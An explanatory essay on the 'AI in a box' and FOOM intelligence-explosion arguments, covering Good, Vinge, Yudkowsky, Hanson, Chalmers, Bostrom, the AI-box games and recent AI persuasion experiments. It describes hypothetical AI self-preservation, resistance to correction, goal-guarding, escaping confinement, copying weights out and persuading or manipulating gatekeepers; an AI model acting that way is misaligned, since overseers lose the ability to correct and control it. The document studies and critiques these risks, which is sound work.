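# AI in a box and the FOOM intelligence explosion: the argument and its critics

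## What do "AI in a box" and "FOOM" mean, and where do they come from?

"AI in a box" and "FOOM" are names for two ideas about artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than its makers. The first concerns whether people could use such a machine safely by cutting it off from the rest of the world. The second concerns whether an AI that works on improving AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone had time to respond. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has long been associated with an argument that combines the two, in which one AI improves itself so fast that it outstrips the rest of the world and no box can hold it. The economist Robin Hanson disputed that argument at length in 2008, and the debate has continued since.

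The box is easy to picture. A computer sits in a locked room with no network connection and no machinery attached. It has a screen and a keyboard, and through them it exchanges text with one person, the gatekeeper, who controls whether it ever gets out. The gatekeeper can ask for a mathematical proof or a drug design and read the answer. Boxing means confining an AI in this way, by restricting its channels to the outside world. Doubts about it centre on the one channel that has to stay open. A machine nobody can talk to is of no use, and a machine somebody can talk to may talk that person round. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has staged the scene as a game, with a human playing the AI.)

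FOOM, a word that imitates the sound of a sudden burst, describes an AI rapidly becoming far more capable by improving itself. For example, a program that writes software about as well as its programmers might be left to work on its own code overnight. By midnight it is a little better at programming, so the next improvement comes sooner, and the one after that is larger. By morning it is far more capable than any of the programmers.

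The overnight picture rests on recursive self-improvement, which is AI work that improves AI, including its ability to make further improvements. One system might edit itself or many systems might build a successor, as long as the ability to improve also grows. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) sorted self-modifying software into three levels on this basis, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) illustrates them. At the first level, some computer viruses rewrite their own code without getting better at anything. At the second, a program that searches for better neural-network designs finds them, but its search method stays the same, so the returns shrink. The method of improvement itself improves only at the third level, where each gain can help produce the next.

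An intelligence explosion is a possible feedback process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems and capability rises ever faster. The definition doesn't specify how long this takes or how many companies and countries take part. FOOM is a sudden, local intelligence explosion, in which one system goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in a short time. A person can therefore expect machines to speed up progress enormously and still reject FOOM, which is roughly Hanson's position.

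### From Good to Bostrom

The idea is older than these terms, and *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) collects early statements of it. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann reasoned that a machine that builds other machines will usually produce something simpler than itself, but that above a critical size the process could become "explosive", with each machine producing a more capable one. In 1951 Alan Turing thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

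Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism for the idea. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested building an artificial brain at the level of a small lizard and then, at many times the expense, one at the level of a human baby. People would train it much like a child, through demonstration and positive and negative reinforcement. Then they would teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought "explosive" progress in science would follow, meaning progress far faster than any science had ever seen. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

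*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the text that later writers cite. Its best-known passage, reprinted by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The passage argues that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

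Good favoured building the machine, and the abstract of his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. But the proviso about docility kept bothering him, and in a 1970 article that Muehlhauser excerpts, he explained why nobody should count on being able to switch the machine off. It could recommend who should be appointed to operate it, recommend good pay for them, and select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people had better watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

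Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity", which became a more popular name for the explosion. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also made an early case against boxing. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that rules or physical confinement would let people examine and use the results of superhuman machines safely. Vinge answered with a thought experiment about a person locked in a house, with a limited data line to captors who think a million times more slowly. Every half-minute for the captors gives the prisoner about a year to think. Vinge argued that, over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely devise some "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release. The example depends heavily on the gap in speed, and Vinge himself regarded sheer speed as the weak form of superhuman intelligence.

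Yudkowsky added the self-editing program to the argument. In *Re: AI*, a message to an online discussion, Yudkowsky (1999) laid claim to the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again. This continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or is clever enough to create new infrastructure rapidly, by which Yudkowsky meant nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. He also said he was certainly not worried about seed AI becoming humanity's nemesis.

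A year later he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its goal, according to the history on its website, was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to see a problem in making such an AI's goals match human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already set out design features for a benevolent machine. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute was renamed MIRI in 2013, and it now calls for a stop to all AI development until someone has solved the problem of matching an AI's goals to human values.

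The word FOOM became popular through a debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* places the main exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and a live round at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. MIRI published both rounds as a book of the same name (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Early on, Hanson tried to summarize Yudkowsky's argument that a single computer might go within days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world, because a machine can rewrite all its code and a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins whatever its starting point. Hanson did not believe that one small project could outpace everyone else.

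In the live round, Hanson called the scenario a "box in a basement". That box is a computer that someone switches on, and nobody is trying to confine it. Readers who come to the debate from the literature on boxing can easily confuse the two meanings of "box".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider public. Bostrom held that once machines reached human level, far greater intelligence would most likely follow surprisingly quickly and be very difficult to control. He recommended confinement only as a supplement to giving the machine the right goals. The book made a New York Times list of bestselling science books that August, the same month Elon Musk endorsed its warning. In 2015 Sam Altman called it the best thing he had read on the risks of AI, and later that year he and Musk helped found the AI company OpenAI.

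### Why the machine's goals matter

Speed and escape would be much less alarming in an AI that had the goals its makers intended. An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those. A system has a goal, in this sense, if its behaviour reliably steers towards some outcome, even if it has no feelings or desires. Homing missiles meet this definition, and Good pointed out in 1962 that they behave as if they had motives. Two further ideas explain why MIRI and Bostrom expected misalignment to be dangerous.

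Bostrom called the first the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any goal can go with high intelligence. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and that skill does not determine what the goal is. A chess program that improves from club level to world champion gets better at winning but does not start to care about its opponent's welfare. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise moral truths and act on them. If they are right, a very intelligent machine would correct its own bad goals, and the danger would shrink as intelligence grew. The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how often the methods developers actually use will produce a bad one.

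The second idea, instrumental convergence, is that most goals give a system reasons to seek survival and resources, because it can achieve very little if it has stopped running or lacks the means to act. On his website, Self-Aware Systems, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Running programs on other people's computers would help it play better, so it has a reason to break into them. It may also have a reason to copy itself, so that the copies can play too. It will usually have a reason to keep its goal unchanged, since a robot with a different goal would play less chess. If it can access its source code, it has a reason to improve that too, which is recursive self-improvement. By the same reasoning, a boxed machine that only answers questions would have a motive to get out, since there is more computing power outside.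 The argument applies only to a system that makes plans about the wider world and can carry them out. An ordinary chess program considers only legal moves, so it would not try to acquire more computers, however well it played.

### What an AI system consists of today

Leading AI systems in 2026 are rather different from the program in the overnight story. Each is built around a neural network, a huge arrangement of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions or more adjustable numbers. Engineers don't set these numbers, called weights, by hand. They write a training program that runs the network over enormous quantities of text, measures how badly it predicts each next piece, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Further training rewards useful answers and finished tasks. For a leading model, the whole process takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The result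 is a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run a copy of the model.

A language model on its own turns text into more text. To make it act, developers add a harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work over many steps. When the model produces a command, the harness runs it on a computer, feeds the result back to the model as new text, and prompts it for the next step. This can repeat hundreds of times. The harness may also store the system's notes between steps and control which files and websites it can reach. Anyone who wanted to box such a system would do most of the work in the harness and in the settings of the computers and networks it runs on, without changing the model's weights.

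A company runs many copies of its model at once, not one mind in one machine. It loads the same weights onto many groups of chips, and each group handles many tasks at a time. The copies have identical abilities but get no information about each other's work unless a harness passes messages between them. Adding copies takes more hardware but no further training, whereas each additional human expert needs years of education. Whether a thousand cooperating copies count as one AI or a thousand depends partly on how we define "one AI". Good made this point in 1962, writing that if machines communicated tightly enough, it would be a matter of definition "whether we had one machine or ...".

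Writers around 2008 mostly imagined an AI that would improve itself by editing its own program. Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) described a mind that programmers would assemble from subsystems, each designed for its function. While still weak, the AI would improve small parts of itself against simple measures that the programmers supplied, and it would take on larger parts as its understanding grew. Omohundro, writing on Self-Aware Systems (2007), said a self-improving system would need a model of its own program, its programming language, its hardware and the logic it used to reason. It could then change every aspect of itself. Good's older guess is closer to current practice. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and his baby machine would learn from reinforcement before anyone asked it to design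 a successor.

An AI trying to edit itself has much less to work with if it is a trained network. Its weights have no comments or labels, and neither the model nor its makers can read them like source code to find the line to fix. The usual way to get a more capable model is to write better training code, prepare better data and train again, which both people and AI systems can do. Some systems do modify themselves more directly. Zhang and colleagues sort them by what they change: the instructions given to the model, its stored memories and skills, its weights, or its harness, the code that organises its work. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of their examples, rewrites its own harness. New harness code can be used as soon as it is finished, but new weights for a leading model usually require another long run on thousands of chips, a delay that the program in the overnight story didn't face.

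## What does the argument claim, step by step?

Nobody at MIRI published the argument as a numbered list. Its steps lie scattered through Good's 1965 paper, Yudkowsky's essays and the debate with Hanson. Put together, they run like this:

1. Someone builds an AI that can do AI research.
2. Each improvement pays for a larger or faster next one.
3. The process is quick and stays inside one system.
4. By default, that system's goals are not ours.
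5. Nobody can confine it.
6. So it decides the future, and its makers get one try at building it right.

Statements 1 to 3 describe FOOM, 4 and 5 explain why it would be a threat, and 6 is the conclusion. Yudkowsky (2013) put the conclusion a little more cautiously in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, writing that the preferences of the first AI to strongly improve itself could determine most of what happens afterwards. Bostrom was more cautious still. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of his book, his central thesis is that an explosion is "a serious possibility" and human extinction "a plausible default outcome" of it.

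The starting point can be less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine. Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection produced the human brain without foresight, so a designer of minds need not be brilliant if it can try enough designs. He guessed that the loop would start somewhere between a better optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) and a large group of minds like John von Neumann's running at high speed. An AI at that point might be excellent at computer science but very bad at persuading people. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term recursive self-improvement even where people still do almost all the work, so on that usage the first premise becomes true gradually.

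### The chain reaction

Most of Yudkowsky's paper is about the second premise, which he framed as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its thinking to get faster chips, more chips or better algorithms, all of which let it do more thinking. The return is how much further improvement each improvement produces.

To show how much depends on that number, Yudkowsky used the analogy of a nuclear pile, which *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* traces to his 2008 writing. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, which may split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next round for each neutron in this one. If the pile starts with a million neutrons and k is 0.99, about 43 are left after 1,000 rounds. If k is 1.01, there are about 21 billion.

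Adding uranium bricks to a heap raises k, because a neutron then meets more atoms before it escapes. One more layer can turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows. For AI, k is the number of further improvements that one improvement leads to. A long record of systems that improved themselves a little and then stalled would therefore not show that the next one must stall too.

A chain reaction that is dying out can still produce many neutrons. If each neutron yields 0.99 new ones on average, a million neutrons lead to a total of about 100 million, including the original million, before the reaction ends. Similarly, a self-improvement process that peters out could first make a system much more capable.

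The pile also shows why the length of each round matters. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first such reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, with k at 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late, from the decay of fission products, and k would have been below one without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes roughly 1,150 rounds in both cases, so the thousandfold difference in speed comes entirely from the generation time, which is how long one round takes.

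Yudkowsky calls the dangerous case "prompt" supercritical. In this case, the AI gets large returns and can reinvest them at once by rewriting its software or by renting or stealing existing computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. A system that has to train new weights for weeks or months at each round is closer to the nuclear pile that relies on delayed neutrons, whatever its k.

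He warned that "no argument by analogy is intended" and named two ways the comparison fails. Uranium doesn't push the control rod back out, whereas an AI with a goal would look for a way around whatever was slowing it. Fermi's understanding of neutrons also let him calculate in advance which layer of bricks would start the reaction, but nobody has a comparable theory of how hard it is to improve a mind.

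More important for premise 2, an AI's k would change as the system changed, whereas the pile's k stayed constant while the neutrons multiplied. The AI's k would fall as the easy improvements ran out, or rise as the AI became a better researcher and found more of them. If k and the generation time are both fixed, growth is only exponential. Super-exponential growth requires k to keep rising or the generation time to keep shrinking.

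Yudkowsky described three possible worlds. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is well below one, because ever greater effort produces only small gains. For example, if the gain is the logarithm of the effort, a million units of thinking yield a gain of 6, and adding those 6 to the effort raises the gain to only 6.000003. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one, as it seems to be for the world economy. AI then adds to growth gradually, and no single system matters much compared with everyone else's work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who expected the economy to end up doubling every month to a year. In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above one and the rounds are short.

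### The evidence from brains

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting the third world was human evolution. On the dates he used, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each step up in intelligence had required ten times as much selection as the one before, the second interval should have been far longer than the first. He allowed that selection on brains had probably intensified, which would account for the apparent acceleration, but he still thought the timeline made steeply falling returns unlikely.

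His second argument was about brain size. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' and use around a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being very useful to our ancestors, a mutation that made the brain more efficient would have led to a smaller brain, because a smaller one could do the same work. Similarly, someone whose rooms are bright enough spends less on lighting after buying efficient bulbs. But brains grew, so better wiring must have made additional brain more valuable, and the extra brain must have made further improvements in wiring more valuable.

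Yudkowsky then "folds in" the curve by considering an AI that could use each gain in intelligence to look for the next. Natural selection applied fairly steady pressure from outside, and no *Homo erectus* ever used its intelligence to redesign its children's brains. He reasoned that if steady pressure produced steady gains, pressure that grows with every gain should produce faster and faster gains.

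The fossils suggest only that returns to a constant outside push did not collapse on the way to *Homo sapiens*. Whether k exceeds one depends on how an AI's own contribution compares with the effort its next improvement requires, which fossils can't show. Yudkowsky conceded that the brain-size data provide very little quantitative information. He also accepted that there has been no strong pressure for larger brains in recent evolution, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do.

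A rival explanation for human success is that people outstripped chimpanzees chiefly because language lets knowledge build up across a population, and a species crosses that threshold only once. Yudkowsky replied that humans may have barely crossed it. People pass on skills slowly through speech and writing, while AIs could copy whole skills from one mind to another. Such copying might be a large advantage, or it might add little to what language had already achieved.

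Of the evidence Yudkowsky lists, the record of science fits his argument least well. The number of papers published worldwide doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspected that social factors reduce the average researcher's contribution about as fast as the field can add researchers. He may be right, but the simpler explanation is that discoveries get harder, and an AI improving AI would be doing something much closer to research than to evolution. His best reply is that all those scientists had the same kind of brain, so science has never had a chance to use its discoveries to make researchers more intelligent.

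Chess programs provide evidence for both sides. A given program's rating rises only steadily as its computing power grows exponentially. Better software, written by human programmers, has raised ratings much more. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of around 2,700, and Deep Rybka 3 later reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power.

### Chalmers's and Bostrom's versions

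The philosopher David Chalmers had already set the explosion out as a formal argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone can accept all three premises and reject FOOM.

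Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ relies on what he called an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can readily improve. A training program is extendible because people can improve it and run it for longer. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because parents can't make a genius by trying harder.

The step to AI++ requires a stronger assumption, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can then build one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, which corresponds to k = 1/2 in the chain reaction. Intelligence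 would then level off about 21% above where it began.

These percentages assume a scale for measuring intelligence, and Chalmers acknowledged that an argument that works on one scale can fail on another. For example, a quantity that doubles every generation rises by only the same amount each generation on a logarithmic scale. He therefore restated the argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires some ability that helps a system create systems with more of the same ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. Increasing that ability must also increase others that we care about, such as doing science or waging war. An AI that became superb only at programming would not be much of a threat, unless it could use that skill to develop the other abilities.

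This restatement is Chalmers's most useful addition because it shows which claims a critic could challenge. The self-amplifying ability might not exist, or might run into diminishing returns. It might exist but fail to bring the other abilities with it. Or something such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest might stop anyone from using it. Chalmers thought this last group of obstacles, and motives in particular, was the most likely to prevent an explosion.

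Bostrom's version is a formula. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, gives it as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the work that people and machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that work, so the higher it is, the less the system improves for a given amount of work. This formula describes the speed of improvement, whereas Yudkowsky's k and the proportionality thesis don't include time. Bostrom called a rise from human level to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

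The formula also separates the effort put into improving the system from recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. Suppose human researchers supply 100 units of effort and the AI supplies 1. Doubling the AI's contribution raises the total from 101 to 102, an increase of about 1 percent. Once the AI supplies 1,000, doubling its contribution raises the total from 1,100 to 2,100 and nearly doubles the rate of progress. The crossover, Bostrom's term for the point after which most of the improvement comes from the system itself, lies between these two cases. Even after the crossover, progress speeds up only if recalcitrance rises more slowly than effort, because the rate stays the same if both double.

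The formula is weak as a prediction because nobody can independently measure either term. Any history of progress therefore fits it after the fact, since a sudden jump could be attributed to low recalcitrance and a plateau to high recalcitrance.

### From fast growth to one try

The argument next claims that one system would get far ahead of all others, the step Hanson rejected above all. Fast growth alone doesn't ensure this, because knowledge normally spreads. Yudkowsky noted, for example, that China could grow faster than Australia by importing knowledge from elsewhere. Early humans, however, pulled ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. Yudkowsky expected AI to be more like the human case, mainly because he expected the returns to be huge. If one project is seven days ahead when its AI starts improving explosively, it could gain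 a lead that no one else could close.

The orthogonality thesis implies only that a bad outcome is possible, but the argument depends on it being likely. To argue that it is likely, Yudkowsky claimed that human values are complicated and fragile. He wrote that dialling nine-tenths of his phone number correctly does not connect you to someone who is 90% similar to him. The comparison illustrates the claim but doesn't support it, since small errors often do little harm. A recipe with slightly too much flour still makes a cake. One of the main disagreements among people who accept the rest of the argument is whether an AI's goals are more like the phone number or the cake.

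Chalmers extended the worry about the one open channel to an AI that never talks to anyone. Even if the AI were confined to a simulated world, people would have to observe that world to get any use from it, and observing it lets information out. He thought that a far superhuman machine that wanted to escape almost certainly would. He had more hope of confining the early, weaker systems for a while. Like Vinge, he reasoned from a thought experiment, not from any trial of an actual box.

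The conclusion that there is only one try follows if the earlier steps hold. A machine with its own goals would have reason to resist correction and, by then, the means to do so. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a critic's reconstruction of Bostrom's argument, uses Bostrom's term for this position, a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that no power on Earth could stop the machine.

### Which premises could fail without saving us?

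If the conclusion needed five independent premises, each 80% likely, its probability would be about 33%. Multiplying the probabilities is appropriate for the conclusion as worded, in which one system decides the future, but not for the broader fear that people will lose control to machines with other goals. That could happen even if several of the premises were false.

Even if AI self-improvement stalls, human researchers might still build a superhuman AI through thirty years of ordinary work. If they got its goals wrong and could not contain it, the outcome would be much the same. The slower route would give them time to find and fix mistakes in weaker systems, which could make an enormous difference but would not guarantee a good outcome. How much of the argument depends on a sudden takeoff is still in dispute.

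Many systems might instead advance together, sharing what they learn. Yudkowsky observed that people might be left out of that exchange too, because a newly discovered way of thinking can't be installed in a human brain. Machines would do better investing in one another than in people. A world of many AIs is safer only if some of them have acceptable goals, or if the rivalry between them lets people bargain.

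The expected outcome would change most if the premise about goals were false. That premise is logically independent of the premises about growth, because how fast a system improves doesn't determine what it is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky said explicitly that a FOOM need not be bad. If an AI reliably did what its makers intended, the problem would instead be who those makers were and what they wanted.

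A box that successfully confined a system would also help, but only the developers who used it, and only while they kept using it. How hard a system is to confine depends on what it can do, so one that gained the same abilities slowly would be just as hard to confine.

The argument also relies on a premise missing from the list, that intelligence turns quickly into power over the world. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, challenged this premise with a simulation. An agent works through a pool of mostly useless ideas and has to test each one it picks. Its intelligence is the chance that it goes straight to the best useful idea instead of picking at random. A very intelligent agent does so 90% of the time and an ordinary one 10% of the time, so the first can be at most nine times as fast. If one idea in ten is useful,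 random picks sometimes succeed too, and the first agent is less than five times as fast. An agent that always picked the best idea needed about 900 units of time to finish in a world of slow physical experiments and about 9 in a digital one.

The ceiling of nine is built into the model, because Luuk's intelligent agent can't design a quicker test, run several at once or think of an idea that wasn't in the pool. People who expect an explosion think it would do those things. The gap between the two worlds is more persuasive. Thinking can only partly shorten the time that drug trials and new factories take. Much software research has no such delay, though training a large model has some, and Luuk treats purely digital domains as the weak point in the defence.

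Luuk also explains why a failed box is dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. A person or machine with a good recipe and the right access can do great harm without being especially clever. In the paper's plainest case, something capable of causing a catastrophe already exists behind a narrow barrier of permissions, and an intruder needs only to get past it.

People could lose the ability to correct an AI even if it never became more intelligent. If an AI about as capable as a competent programmer had goals its makers did not intend, and got a copy of its weights onto a computer outside their control, they could switch off or retrain the copy they still had, but not the escaped one.

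Escape could also come before the explosion. Chalmers noted that a mind in a simulated world can grow only as far as the computer running that world permits. Outside, it could acquire more computers, which would bring it closer to an explosion. If the explosion instead happened inside a box that held, its makers would have a very capable but confined AI that had not yet harmed anyone.

### The argument in 2025

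Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their claim is limited to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding, a condition the title omits.

They keep the premises about goals and confinement, and the premise that there is only one try. Their argument about goals now starts from how engineers make AI. A modern system's motives emerge from training, which rewards behaviour, and nobody designs them by hand. In their analogy, evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness, and people then invented sweeteners with no calories. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly end up wanting something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training.

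Proponents describe the single try as a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone and its makers can test and repair it, and "after", when it is strong enough to kill everyone. A method of control has to work the first time it faces conditions that nobody could safely test. They liken this to a space probe, which engineers can't retrieve for repairs after launch. They also use the nuclear reactor again, as an example of a system that leaves its operators little margin for error and little time to react.

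Yudkowsky and Soares no longer rely on an intelligence explosion. AI that builds smarter AI could still make matters worse, but their argument is meant to hold even if human researchers do all the building. The book leaves out the seed AI that edits its own source code and the analysis of returns. In its fictional scenario, an AI escapes and gathers money, computers and human helpers well before it becomes vastly more intelligent. They have also given up on Yudkowsky's earlier programme. In 2013 he still thought it should be possible, "in principle and in difficult practice", to design an AI with goals its programmers had chosen. By 2025 he and Soares wanted governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

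The newer version is harder to refute because its central claim no longer depends on FOOM. But the claim that developers get only one try now needs more support. If capability rises gradually, developers get many tries with systems slightly weaker than the fatal one. Yudkowsky and Soares then have to show that what people learn from those systems would fail at the last step. The older version didn't need to show this, because a sudden explosion would leave little chance to learn from such systems.

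## Could a superhuman AI be kept in a box?

Vinge and Chalmers both concluded from thought experiments that a far superhuman machine would get out of its box. Premise 5 of the argument, that nobody can confine the system, needs better support than that. Some evidence now exists about the person at the other end of the text channel, the part of the box that worried them most.

### The AI-box games

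In 2002 Yudkowsky kept meeting people who planned to keep a superhuman AI in its box until it had convinced them that it was safe. They could not imagine anything it might type that would make them release it against their will. He offered to play the AI in a game where the AI and a gatekeeper talk in a private text channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper says beforehand that he will not release the AI, and he receives a small sum if it is still in the box at the end.

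Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both let him out. Before his game, McFadzean knew that Russell had given in but still thought nothing could persuade him. Other people then offered thousands of dollars if Yudkowsky could persuade them to let him out. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two, then stopped with three wins in five games.

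The first two games had no agreed rules beyond the two-hour minimum and a promise of secrecy. Under the protocol that Yudkowsky wrote afterwards, the AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count as a win. The gatekeeper must keep talking but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. In other respects the protocol favours the AI. The AI player decides the result of every test, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the player can reply "here's a cure for cancer" and both must treat it as genuine. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The gatekeeper must also decide alone.

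Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* reports that many, but not all, of his gatekeepers let him out, and gives no exact count. His games had no time limit, and he approached the players himself, whereas Yudkowsky's players had approached him. Other people have played since, sometimes under different rules. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reported two wins, found Yudkowsky's rules lacking and wrote a modified set.

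Yudkowsky explained at the time that he wanted to prove wrong the people who couldn't imagine being persuaded. One win was enough for that, and he had several. Someone who sincerely believes that no words could persuade him may be mistaken, even when the words come from another human.

The games are much weaker evidence about how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins in five games would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample was not random, because Yudkowsky at first accepted only people who advocated boxing, and the later gatekeepers approached him and offered money.

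Because the transcripts are secret, outsiders can't tell what persuaded the gatekeepers. A gatekeeper may have conceded for a reason unrelated to whether an AI can be boxed, such as thinking that a win for the AI would make people take the danger more seriously. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that readers couldn't look at the winning argument and insist that it would never have worked on them. He has said that he used no special trick, but he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

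Because a human plays the AI, escape could be easier or harder in the game than from a real box. A superhuman AI might argue far better than Yudkowsky, and for years rather than two hours. But a real gatekeeper would also have defences that the game rules out. A reader commenting on *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a game that the AI player lost, said he would respond to a real boxed AI by thinking its argument over for a night and running it past other clever people. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers but left them for others to try. His version therefore tests a poor design, in which the person who talks to the AI also has sole authority to release it. A sensible laboratory would give control of the AI's network connection to people who never talk to it.

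A real gatekeeper would also face arguments that might be true. According to LessWrong Wiki, a boxed AI could, for example, promise to cure all diseases if it had outside resources, or predict a disaster and point out afterwards that it could have prevented it. A gatekeeper in the game loses nothing by refusing a cure, but if a real AI had one, people would die because of the refusal, and the gatekeeper might be unable to tell whether the offer was honest.

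### What experiments on persuasion add

In 2002, any claim about how persuasive an AI could be was a guess. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured AI persuasiveness in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000.

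The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something neutral, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. In a separate test, professional fundraisers and an AI each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

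Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, but accurate claims persuaded people no better than inaccurate ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims.

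The designers of a box could use that result, because it is easy to slow the channel and shorten the messages. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points when the researchers asked the same people again, typically ten months later. That fading would help little with a gatekeeper, who has to give in only once.

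Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) got a very different result in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 people use it for a month before the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

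Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If answers to one question had been votes on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert campaign would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

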